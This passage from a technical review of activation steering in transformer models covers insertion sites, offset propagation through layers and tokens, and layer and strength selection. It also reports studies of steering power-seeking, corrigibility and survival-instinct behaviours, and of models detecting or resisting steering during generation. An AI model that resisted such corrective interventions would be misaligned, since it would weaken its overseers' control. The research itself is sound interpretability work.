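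LoRA had roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as the layer-output edit. It scored 2.2 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning on the two smallest models, but 0.8 and 0.1 points above it on the two largest. On a test of open-ended instructions, the layer-output edit won 11.3 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, LoRA won 10.5 per cent and full fine-tuning won 11.5 per cent. With standard errors of about half a point, these differences are too small to rank the methods. In a reinforcement-learning test on GSM8K, the edit led LoRA more clearly, with 84.7 per cent to LoRA's 81.5 per cent.

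The study also compares its method with ReFT (representation fine-tuning), a 2024 method that trains a low-rank linear edit to the hidden state. ReFT fell 2.8 to 10.9 points short of full fine-tuning. The choice of site is unlikely to explain this gap, because ReFT also acts on the residual stream and did so at every layer in this test. The two methods differ mainly in how they constrain the edit. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not fully separate the effect of where to intervene from the effect of how.

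A simpler version trains one constant vector per layer. On Llama 3.1 8B it came within 1.7 points of full fine-tuning, while LoFiT and JoLA, which train edits to attention heads, fell about 9 points short. Most of the constant vectors' lead comes from Winogrande, where both head-level methods scored around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Without that benchmark, the lead is little more than a point. On Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 4B, LoFiT was slightly ahead of the constant vectors.

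All of these edits, including the constant vectors, were trained on the task in question. The results give no reason to add a difference-in-means vector at the layer output rather than the feedforward output, because adding a constant offset has the same effect at either site.

### Before attention or after it

The remaining choice for a constant offset is between the layer input and the stream between the sublayers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* compared these sites in the last layer of two models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a vector at that layer's input, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They then moved the vector to other sites and measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

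Moving the vector past attention kept over half of its benefit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving it past the whole layer also lowered accuracy. In Qwen, passing the vector through a single value projection restored the benefit lost by skipping attention, whereas no single query or key projection had much effect. This fits the algebra, because the vector's contribution through the values is a constant vector that does not depend on the attention weights, so an offset added after attention could include it from the start.

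The researchers then trained a new vector directly between the sublayers:

| Vector in the last layer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Trained at the layer input | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Trained between the sublayers | 38.8 | 19.9 |

The new vector worked as well as the original in both models, although no single head in Llama accounted for attention's contribution. A vector made for one site can therefore lose much of its effect at the other, even when both sites work equally well with their own vectors. It is unclear whether the same holds in the middle of a model, where redirected attention can affect the answer through many more layers.

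Normalisation can also affect the results. In Qwen, vectors trained at the outputs of layers 24 and 25 scored only about 21, while vectors from the layers just before and after scored 35.5 and 38.2. A vector placed after layer 26's input normalisation, and so inside the attention branch, largely avoided the drop.

Torop and colleagues cite a comparison by Im and Li, who steered attention and feedforward outputs both before and after their addition to the residual stream. Steering was generally more effective in the residual stream. In a standard pre-norm model, adding the same constant vector has the same effect before and after the addition, so the advantage probably comes from where the vectors were extracted. The difference in mean feedforward outputs contains only that sublayer's contribution, while the difference in mean hidden states contains the contributions of every layer so far.

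### Steering single heads

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, made head-level edits popular. It ranks heads by how well a linear classifier on each head's output separates positive from negative examples, then adds vectors only to the top-ranked heads. This worked better than steering every head.

With constant vectors and no norm on the attention output, ITI is equivalent to adding one fixed offset between the attention and MLP sublayers of each affected layer. The heads' mean differences, each multiplied by that head's block of the output projection, sum to the mean difference of the whole attention output. Selecting heads leaves out those that separate the examples poorly, so the advantage of head-level steering is that it can produce a cleaner vector.

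*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) used this precision to study how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tracks false beliefs. In a typical story, Alice sees a food truck on one street and leaves before its owner moves it to another. The model has to say where she would look for it. The researchers selected 22 of the model's 1,920 heads and added mean-difference vectors to their outputs. Vectors computed from such stories shifted the logit difference between the two answers by 20.9 more than random vectors of the same length did.

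Vectors computed from stories about outdated photographs moved it by 23.2 logits, and vectors from short Python programs moved it by 15.6. Reversing the vectors' sign reversed the effect. Shuffling the same vectors among the heads kept the effect within 1 logit of zero, so each vector evidently has to pass through the right part of the output projection. The transfer was weaker in some other directions. On questions about photographs, for example, the program vectors had only 23 per cent of the effect of the photograph vectors.

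A narrower insertion point is not always better. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) tried to make two models that accept both sound and text give more weight to the sound. They ran each question once with the recording and once with silence, and took the difference in the outputs of 20 selected heads. They then mapped these differences through the output projection and added the results between the sublayers. Accuracy on an audio test rose from 49.2 to 54.3 per cent in one model and from 64.5 to 67.8 per cent in the other. Using random heads instead made almost no difference.

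Full-width hidden-state differences from the layers that contained those heads worked better still, giving 57.3 and 69.4 per cent. Glazer and colleagues added these to the final hidden state, so the two versions differ in depth as well as width. Both versions compute a new vector for every question, so the results may not carry over to constant offsets.

### Steering the queries

Query edits cannot be rewritten as a constant offset in the stream, because they change which tokens a head attends to. If δ is the vector added to the query at position i, the ratio between the new attention weights on any two positions j and k is

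Ã_ij / Ã_ik = (A_ij / A_ik) × exp(δ · (k_j − k_k) / √128)

where k_j and k_k are the keys at those positions. Attention moves towards tokens whose keys point along δ. In the earlier attention example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0 and the weights about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If δ raises only the third score, from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. With the same values as before, the head's output moves from (0.76, 0.33) to (0.84, 0.58). A query edit can only mix the existing values in new proportions, whereas a value edit can add something that none of the tokens contained.

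An offset at the normalised attention input shifts both the queries and the values, in proportions that the weight matrices fix. Torop and colleagues instead compute a separate vector for each, with its own strength. They tested this method on truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A simple linear classifier separated positive from negative examples well in a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs. Their method gave the best result in 13 of 16 experiments.

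Vectors added to the residual stream also act partly through queries. When Sahin and colleagues added a vector to the input of layer 42, the heads in layers 42 to 46 switched their attention from one location in the story to the other. Copying only the changed queries into an otherwise normal run shifted the answer in the same direction, but less.

Changing attention may make the model overlook information it needs. *Don't Lose Focus* reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 75 of 100 maths problems without steering and 53 with a power-seeking vector added to its queries. In 11 cases, the steered model claimed that necessary information, such as a price, was missing when the problem clearly stated it.

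The researchers' remedy, SKOP, is based on the formula for the attention weights. They run the model on ordinary tasks and find the few tokens that receive 80 per cent of each head's attention. They compare the keys of these tokens with the keys of the rest, then remove the main directions in which they differ from the query vector. They do this only in the 20 per cent of heads where steering disturbs attention most. With SKOP, the model solved 70 of the 100 problems and made the false claim once, while its power-seeking score fell only from 2.50 to 2.43. A cruder version that tried to prevent any change in attention also removed most of the steering effect.

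The study also compares several sites in two models. In the table, behaviour is the average of a language model's ratings for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks.

| Site | Behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B | Ability, Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour, Gemma 9B | Ability, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 59.6 | 1.58 | 57.0 |
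| Residual stream (CAA) | 2.46 | 20.3 | 2.38 | 21.7 |
| Normalised attention input | 2.72 | 16.9 | 2.49 | 15.7 |
| Head outputs (ITI) | 2.44 | 26.4 | 1.97 | 24.6 |
| Queries | 2.61 | 26.6 | 2.15 | 24.8 |
| Queries with SKOP | 2.60 | 55.5 | 2.30 | 50.0 |

The losses in ability are much larger than a careful user would accept. The researchers steered every layer at once and chose the strength that changed behaviour most, regardless of its effect on benchmark scores. Under these conditions, moving from the residual stream to the queries reduced the loss in ability by only a few points, and in Gemma it also weakened the effect on behaviour. The correction produced nearly all of the improvement. A similar correction is harder to derive for the residual stream, where an offset affects much more than the queries.

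## How the offset travels through later layers and tokens

An offset added partway up the stack passes through the later layers at its own position and, from the next attention sublayer onwards, spreads to later tokens. The path through a single position is simpler, and for small offsets it has an approximate formula.

Let F_k(h) stand for everything that layer k adds to a hidden state h, a_k and m_k together, while the states at other positions stay the same. With an offset δ on h_l, layer l+1 produces h_l + δ + F_(l+1)(h_l + δ). Subtracting the unedited result leaves a difference of

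δ_(l+1) = δ + [F_(l+1)(h_l + δ) − F_(l+1)(h_l)]

The part in brackets is the layer's response to the offset. When δ is small, the response is approximately J_(l+1) δ, where J_(l+1) is a d by d matrix called the Jacobian. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one coordinate of the layer's output changes with one coordinate of its input. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the difference after one layer is about (I + J_(l+1)) δ. Repeating this step up to the last layer gives

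δ_L ≈ (I + J_L) … (I + J_(l+2)) (I + J_(l+1)) δ

For an offset after layer 30 of a 32-layer model, the product multiplies out to

δ + J_31 δ + J_32 δ + J_32 J_31 δ

Here δ is the direct effect, and the other three terms make up the indirect effect. An offset added after layer 16 gives 65,536 terms, only one of which is direct.

### What a layer's response does to an offset

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. An offset along an eigenvector of J_k comes out of layer k multiplied by 1 + λ:

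| Eigenvalue λ of J_k | Factor 1 + λ | Effect of one layer | Length after ten such layers, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | The offset grows by half | 57.7 |
| 0 | 1 | The offset passes through unchanged | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | The offset loses a fifth of its length | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0 | The offset disappears | 0 |

The last column assumes that all ten layers share an eigenvector, but real layers generally do not. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. These come in pairs, and each pair rotates the offset within a plane as well as stretching or shrinking it.

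The part of an offset that points along the hidden state has an eigenvalue close to zero, because normalisation removes it before the sublayers run. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason* that the residual connection carries exactly this part forward.

Eigenvalues can be a misleading guide to how much an offset grows when the offset is not along an eigenvector. In layer 2 of the two-dimensional toy model, once the neuron is on, the response to an offset (x, y) is (3y, 0). Both eigenvalues of this response are zero, yet the offset (0, 1) leaves the layer as (3, 1), about three times as long. A matrix like this one, without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, is called "non-normal".

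### Where the formula fails

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* notes that the formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the offset's length. Doubling the offset therefore roughly quadruples the error and doubles the ratio of error to offset.

Two measurements suggest that the linear approximation is good for small disturbances. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the input to single layers of Llama 3.1 8B by up to a tenth of what the previous layer had added. The Jacobian predicted the layer's response with an error of around 5 per cent. Jaca and colleagues made small changes to one token's embedding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exactly linear response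 would give a power of 1.

Offsets that change behaviour are usually much larger than this. Under the formula, doubling the strength c always doubles the indirect effect, which conflicts with the bound that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for the later sublayer outputs. Even moderate offsets can make the formula fail by switching neurons on or off. In the toy model, (0, 1) and (0, −1) did not produce opposite responses, as they would under any single matrix.

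### Measured Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 text samples. Their matrices include the residual connection, so they correspond to I + J_k here. (The layer numbers below count from one, while theirs count from zero.)

In Llama, layers 1 to 5 stretch some directions about a million times more than others. This ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 6 to 20, then rises to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve layers.

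Layers also differ in how much they rotate an offset. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how much the 64 input directions that each layer amplifies most overlap with the corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 in layer 3 to 0.70 in layer 30. An early layer therefore tends to rotate the offsets it amplifies most into very different directions, while a late layer keeps them closer to their original direction.

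This is mostly because the response of late layers to the offset is smaller relative to the part that the residual connection carries through unchanged. With the residual connection subtracted, the overlap stayed below about 0.2 at every depth, so even in late layers the response itself points in a largely different direction from the offset.

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex, which Fernando and Guitchounts take as a sign that trained transformers route information by rotation. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this, since a random matrix of the same size would have about 99 per cent complex eigenvalues.

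They then multiplied the Jacobians together, as in the formula above, and calculated the effective rank of the product from its squared stretch factors. Across all of Llama's layers, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions, and for Gemma it was 5.9. OLMo's was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so training produced most of the narrowing. When they removed the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian but kept the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from about 7 to 45.

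The paper's claim that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end" is too strong, because effective rank depends on relative sizes. A matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only about 20, even though no direction has been lost. The safer conclusion is that a few directions at the bottom of the stack have far more influence on the final state than the rest. A steering vector with even a small component along one of them could have a large effect that has little to do with its intended meaning.

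The calculation also placed each token alone in its context, so it could attend only to itself. These Jacobians therefore leave out how a token in ordinary text divides its attention among many positions, and how an offset can change that division.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a separate vector for each layer and found that they performed about equally well at different depths. To test whether an early vector turns into a later layer's vector as it passes through the model, the researchers measured the cosine between the shift it caused at the later layer and that layer's own trained vector. The cosine fell quickly with distance, until the shift and the trained vector were nearly at right angles. They conclude that vectors at different layers work through different mechanisms.

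### Layers that undo part of the previous layer's work

Patrawala and colleagues asked whether layers build on what the previous layer added. For every pair of layers, they calculated the cosine between the layers' total contributions, a_l + m_l, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If each layer only added new content or strengthened old content, the cosines would be zero or positive.

For neighbouring layers, the average was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 in some cases. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively related. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because these models use dropout (randomly switching off some values during training) after each sublayer.

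A cosine of −0.2 is large in 4,096 dimensions, though it would be small in two. Cosines between the contributions of neighbouring layers at different tokens averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. OLMo 7B learns the effect during training. It was absent early on, emerged about a fifth of the way through, and grew stronger from then on.

Researchers tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. As the contribution grew, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against it, in a roughly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often partly restored it by adding to the residual stream in the missing direction, especially early in the stack.

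They also examined the next layer's Jacobian, excluding the residual connection as in J_k above. They averaged it with its transpose, which gives a symmetric matrix with real eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue means the layer's response to an offset along its eigenvector points partly against the offset. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative.

The correction applies only to some directions. In pairs of layers that showed it, the researchers looked at the fifty largest directions in the earlier contribution. The eigenvalues for these directions clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer opposed some directions at full strength and reinforced others. In pairs without the correction, the eigenvalues clustered near zero.

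A layer can remove an offset from its original direction without removing its influence. Patrawala and colleagues describe an eigenvalue of −1 as a complete reversal, but that holds only along the original direction. The symmetric matrix omits what the layer adds at right angles to the offset. In the toy layer, a small offset along (1, −1) has a symmetric eigenvalue of −1.5, but it leaves the layer longer and pointing along (−2, −1).

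They propose that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context from attention, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would remove those that do not fit. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the finding that correction was more frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation than at ordinary words. A newline in Llama's output averaged 12.4 corrections across all layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

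If the next layer treats a steering vector like any other contribution, it will remove part of the vector. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs large strengths. Consistent with this, the correction weakened once they scaled a layer's contribution to more than two or three times its normal size. However, they scaled vectors that the model itself had produced, and a steering vector may lie mostly in directions that the next layer does not correct.

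### Recovery after an added vector

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can report changes to its own hidden states. They added steering vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" or "origami", then tracked the effect by comparing the edited hidden states with those of a normal run at each later layer.

The cosine similarity between the edited and unedited states returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the added vector decayed roughly exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

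A rising cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without the offset is poor evidence that later layers remove the offset, because the cosine would rise even if the offset had no effect on any layer's update. Suppose the offset is half as long as the original hidden state and at right angles to it, which gives a cosine of 0.89. If the original hidden state grows fourfold over the following layers and the offset stays unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.99.

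The projection is better evidence. It is an absolute length, so it would stay constant if the residual stream only carried the offset along. A decay means that later layers add something that points against the vector, but the two runs may still differ in other directions. In the same study, the model could still use the difference many layers later. When the researchers added a vector to one of ten sentences after layer 3, the model identified the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time.

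This ability fell to chance for vectors added in later layers. Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure partly to recovery. That explanation is hard to follow, because a late offset has fewer layers in which to decay. Their other explanation, that too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer, is more convincing. They also used the same range of vector lengths at every depth, so the late offsets had a lower relative strength.

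### Do the two accounts conflict?

Layer-to-layer correction and recovery are compatible, but correction alone may not explain the exponential decay. If each layer removed 10 per cent of the offset remaining along the vector, the decay would be exponential, with 12 per cent left after 20 layers. The many negative eigenvalues make such repeated small losses plausible.

Patrawala and colleagues found opposition almost only between neighbouring layers. If a steering vector behaved like an ordinary contribution, we would expect it to shrink sharply in the next layer and change little after that. But each layer receives only the sum of everything below it, which doesn't directly show which contributions are recent and which are old. An unusual vector might therefore keep producing a response for as long as it remains in the stream. An experiment could settle the question by measuring both the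 initial drop and any later response for the same vector, layer by layer.

Jaca and colleagues found that a small disturbance to the embedding grew rapidly in the first few layers of their model, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank only near the end. This need not contradict the results of Hahami and colleagues, because Jaca and colleagues measured the disturbance's total length, whereas Hahami and colleagues measured only the part along the original vector. As the toy layer shows, a disturbance can lose its original direction while its total length grows.

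### How other tokens receive the offset

An offset reaches later positions through attention, but the causal mask stops it from affecting earlier ones. Suppose a program adds δ to h_l only at position p. In layer l+1, each attention head computes the key and value for position p from the edited state, so both change. Every later position that attends to p then gets a different attention output. The change continues through the later layers at those positions as well as at p, and it can spread further at each attention sublayer.

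Jaca and colleagues split the change in a head's output into two parts. In the notation used earlier, a small offset changes the output r_i at position i by

Δr_i ≈ Σ_j A_ij Δv_j + Σ_j ΔA_ij v_j

The sum with Δv_j is the effect of copying changed values with the old attention weights, and the sum with ΔA_ij is the effect of attending to different positions. When only position p has an offset, the first sum in layer l+1 is A_ip Δv_p.

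The earlier example had attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and an output of (0.76, 0.33). If an offset on the first token changes only that token's value, to (1, 1), the output becomes (0.76, 1.00). If the offset also changes the token's key so that its score falls from 2 to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output becomes (0.42, 1.00).

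At each receiving position, a head averages the changes in the values rather than adding them up at full strength. But an offset on one early token can affect every later token, so the total effect across a long text may still be large.

### Does attention copy the offset or move?

Hahami and colleagues found that attention moves towards edited tokens. They added a vector to one of five sentences after layer 3 and checked which sentence gained the most attention from the last token of the prompt. In layer 4, the edited sentence gained the most in all 32 heads in every trial. The average rate at which this happened was between 67 and 97 per cent over the next five layers and 37 per cent in the last twelve, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

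The effect on the answer took longer to develop. The logit lens, applied at the last token, gave the correct sentence 28 per cent of the time at layer 5 and 72 per cent at layer 21. An offset on one sentence can also affect the answer regardless of the question. Adding a strong vector after layer 1 raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by about 3.2 when the question was whether the model had detected anything, and by almost exactly the same amount for factual questions such as whether people can breathe underwater.

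Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that changes in attention weights contribute little to steering when a constant vector is present at every token. They studied one behaviour in three chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step of generation, they ran the model without the vector, stored all the attention weights and substituted them for the weights in the steered run. This weakened the steering effect by 8.83 per cent on average. Doing the same with the values weakened it by 64 per cent.

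Another test removed only the vector's own contribution to the values and kept the changes that came through earlier sublayers. This reduced the effect by 47 per cent. Removing the vector from the inputs of the feedforward sublayers reduced it by 45 per cent. Most of the effect in these models therefore came from copying through the values and from the response of the feedforward sublayers.

The two studies probably differ because of where they added the vector. Adding it to one sentence makes that sentence's keys different from all the others, which changes how attention is distributed. When the vector is added to every token, all the keys shift in a similar way, and the effect largely cancels out. Attention can still change in that case because the queries change too. Cheng and colleagues' finding covers only one behaviour and one steering layer per model, so other vectors may rely more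 on changing attention.

### What remains in the cache

During generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. If a program adds an offset only to the prompt tokens, the cache holds the edited keys and values for all layers above the insertion point. Every new token can still attend to them after the program stops adding the offset.

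*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) adds a vector at the image positions while a model that accepts images processes the prompt. The model then generates an answer of up to 16 tokens without further changes, so the edit persists only through the cache.

An offset can also affect later tokens through the generated text. In the experiments of Jaca and colleagues, a slightly disturbed run usually produced the same tokens as the original at first, and the difference between the two runs' hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually the disturbed run produced a different token, and the texts then quickly diverged because each new token became part of the input for the next. An offset after the last layer can affect later tokens only through the generated text. Offsets in the upper layers may also depend heavily on this path, since Csordás and colleagues found that skipping late layers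 hardly changes later tokens.

### Resistance during generation

A model's output can also recover while the offset is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday or technical subjects while adding a sparse-autoencoder direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token.

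In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. Its answer began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained an odd reference to Snell's law, from optics.

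Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers and improved in about half of those cases, so it recovered in 3.8 per cent of all steered answers. The rate was below 1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude answers that drifted back to the subject without comment. The comparison included only one large model, so it doesn't show that size caused the difference.

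The researchers then looked for features involved in the recovery and found 26 in Llama 3.3 70B whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that belonged to a different question. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Setting random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce recoveries. On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 features reduced recoveries by 30 to 45 per cent.

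These features contribute to recovery, but most restarts happened without them. About half of the features were more active when the text was on topic. McKenzie and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

Another test shows that the irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart, so it does not need to detect the offset. The researchers took the beginnings of steered answers, including the irrelevant text, and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of these restarts succeeded. Under steering, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases. The offset makes restarts rarer and less successful.

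Why the answer stays on topic after a restart is less clear. In 447 recoveries, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on a separate relevance scale. When the researchers instead gave the steered model a relevant opening of the same length, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. They conclude that relevant context explains only about half of the improvement. This estimate may be too low, because the 447 recoveries were successful by definition, while the other continuations included failures.

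Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject after going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

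## Choosing the layer, the token positions and the strength

Adding a steering vector requires choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a strength. To choose, researchers usually build a vector for each layer, test it at several strengths on examples that weren't used to build it, and keep the best setting. They then need a third set of examples for the final test, because the best score among a hundred settings is usually partly due to luck.

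### How a scan works

Raj scanned four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) with CAA vectors for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. Each example is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to compute the vector, 300 to choose the setting and 300 to test it. For corrigibility, which had the smallest set, the numbers were 204, 68 and 68.

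The score for one example is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two answers:

π = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

Here z⁺ is the logit of that answer and z⁻ the logit of the other. Logits of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.73.

In the first pass, Raj tests strengths of −1 and +1 after each layer and finds the layer where the average score differs most between the two. The second pass covers the nine layers centred on that one, at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each of these layers, Raj adds the largest increase in the score at any positive strength to the largest decrease at any negative strength, then picks the layer with the highest total. In a model with 32 layers, this takes 64 steered settings in the first pass and 72 in the second, with some settings appearing in both.

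Raj chooses the strength only after fixing the layer, subject to the limits on lost accuracy described earlier. The three benchmarks are MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Fixing the layer first saves many runs, but it can miss a layer where the vector is slightly weaker but does much less damage.

The effect on behaviour was almost as large on new questions, with an average gain of 0.124, as on the questions used for selection, where it was 0.125. The limits on lost ability were harder to meet. Under the one-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, so the low pass rate under this limit came almost entirely from lost accuracy.

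A scan based on two-way choices is also a weak guide to written answers. Raj had a language model rate answers to 24 open questions per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The sycophancy score changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when the vector was subtracted and 2.77 when it was added. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with subtraction, but also fell slightly, to 2.51, with addition. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both subtraction and addition. For a behaviour that matters mainly in written answers, scanning written answers is safer, although it takes longer.

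### The layers that scans select

The table lists the layers Raj selected. Layer numbers from here on are as published. Raj counts from zero, so layer 13 produces h_14.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
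| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Immediate rewards | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

In the first three models, which have 32 layers each, the selected layers lie between 35% and 52% of the way from the first layer to the last. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, they lie between 63% and 70%. The choice of layer depended less on the behaviour than on the model, since the selections within any one model span no more than five layers.

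Researchers usually give two reasons why middle layers work well. In the early layers, the hidden state may not yet contain the concept, so the difference between positive and negative examples mostly reflects their wording. An offset added in the late layers can act through only the few remaining sublayers, and it barely affects later tokens except by changing the generated text.

The first reason may have more to do with how people make vectors than with the layers themselves. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained separately for each layer performed about equally well at different depths. An early layer can apparently be steered with the right vector, but taking a difference of means may not produce it.

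A scan with the same strengths at every layer can also apply a different relative strength at each one, because both the hidden state and the CAA vectors get longer with depth. Raj avoided this in a separate experiment by fixing the relative strength at 0.20. At seven depths, Raj steered each behaviour and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. The average effect was about 0.036 near 0.42 of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, so middle layers respond more strongly even at the same relative strength. These effects were unintended, however, so the layers that steer best may also have the most side effects.

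### Does the best layer depend on the task?

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, argue that the best layer varies by task. They kept only the part of each CAA vector along "flat" directions, in which the model's loss has the least curvature. They then counted how often the vector pushed the first token of the answer the wrong way. The table gives the best layer for each task, with the share of wrong pushes in brackets.

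| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Their explanation is that different concepts become separable from surface features, such as wording, at different depths. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. They tested only three layers for each task and model, and the three often differed between tasks. For Mistral, they tested layers 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy and layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal, so the two tasks could not have had the same best layer. In Raj's scan of all 32 layers, Mistral's best layer was 13 for both tasks. Several of the layers that did best in the table also moved most inputs in the wrong direction, so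 being the best of three does not mean much.

### Depth and dose

Late layers can also look bad when a scan uses strengths that do not suit them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal. For each feature, they looked for the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. They used the same grid of strengths, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer.

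In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, 12 per cent of the features never reached the threshold at layer 20, and 27 per cent never reached it at layer 22. The main analysis leaves out layer 24 because the text became so incoherent there. In Gemma 2 9B, the share that never reached the threshold rose from 3 per cent at layer 20 to 46 per cent at layer 36. The paper concludes that steering gets harder towards the output.

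Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to the size of the intervention. They scaled each strength setting by the typical length of the activations, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same settings produced an intervention about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. This may not fully explain the collapse, because if the hidden states were also 2.5 times as long, the intervention was about the same size relative to them at both layers.

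The strengths in the grid seem to have been too high for the late layer of the smaller model and too low for the late layer of the larger one, so neither result shows how well a late layer works at a suitable strength. Khan and colleagues recommend calibrating the grid for each layer. The simplest way is to set the strengths as fractions of the average length of the hidden state at that layer.

### Predicting the layer without a scan

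A quicker approach is to score each layer from the hidden states used to compute the steering vectors, without any steering. LayerNavigator, a 2025 method, sums two scores for each layer. One measures how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector, and the other measures how closely the difference within each pair aligns with that vector.

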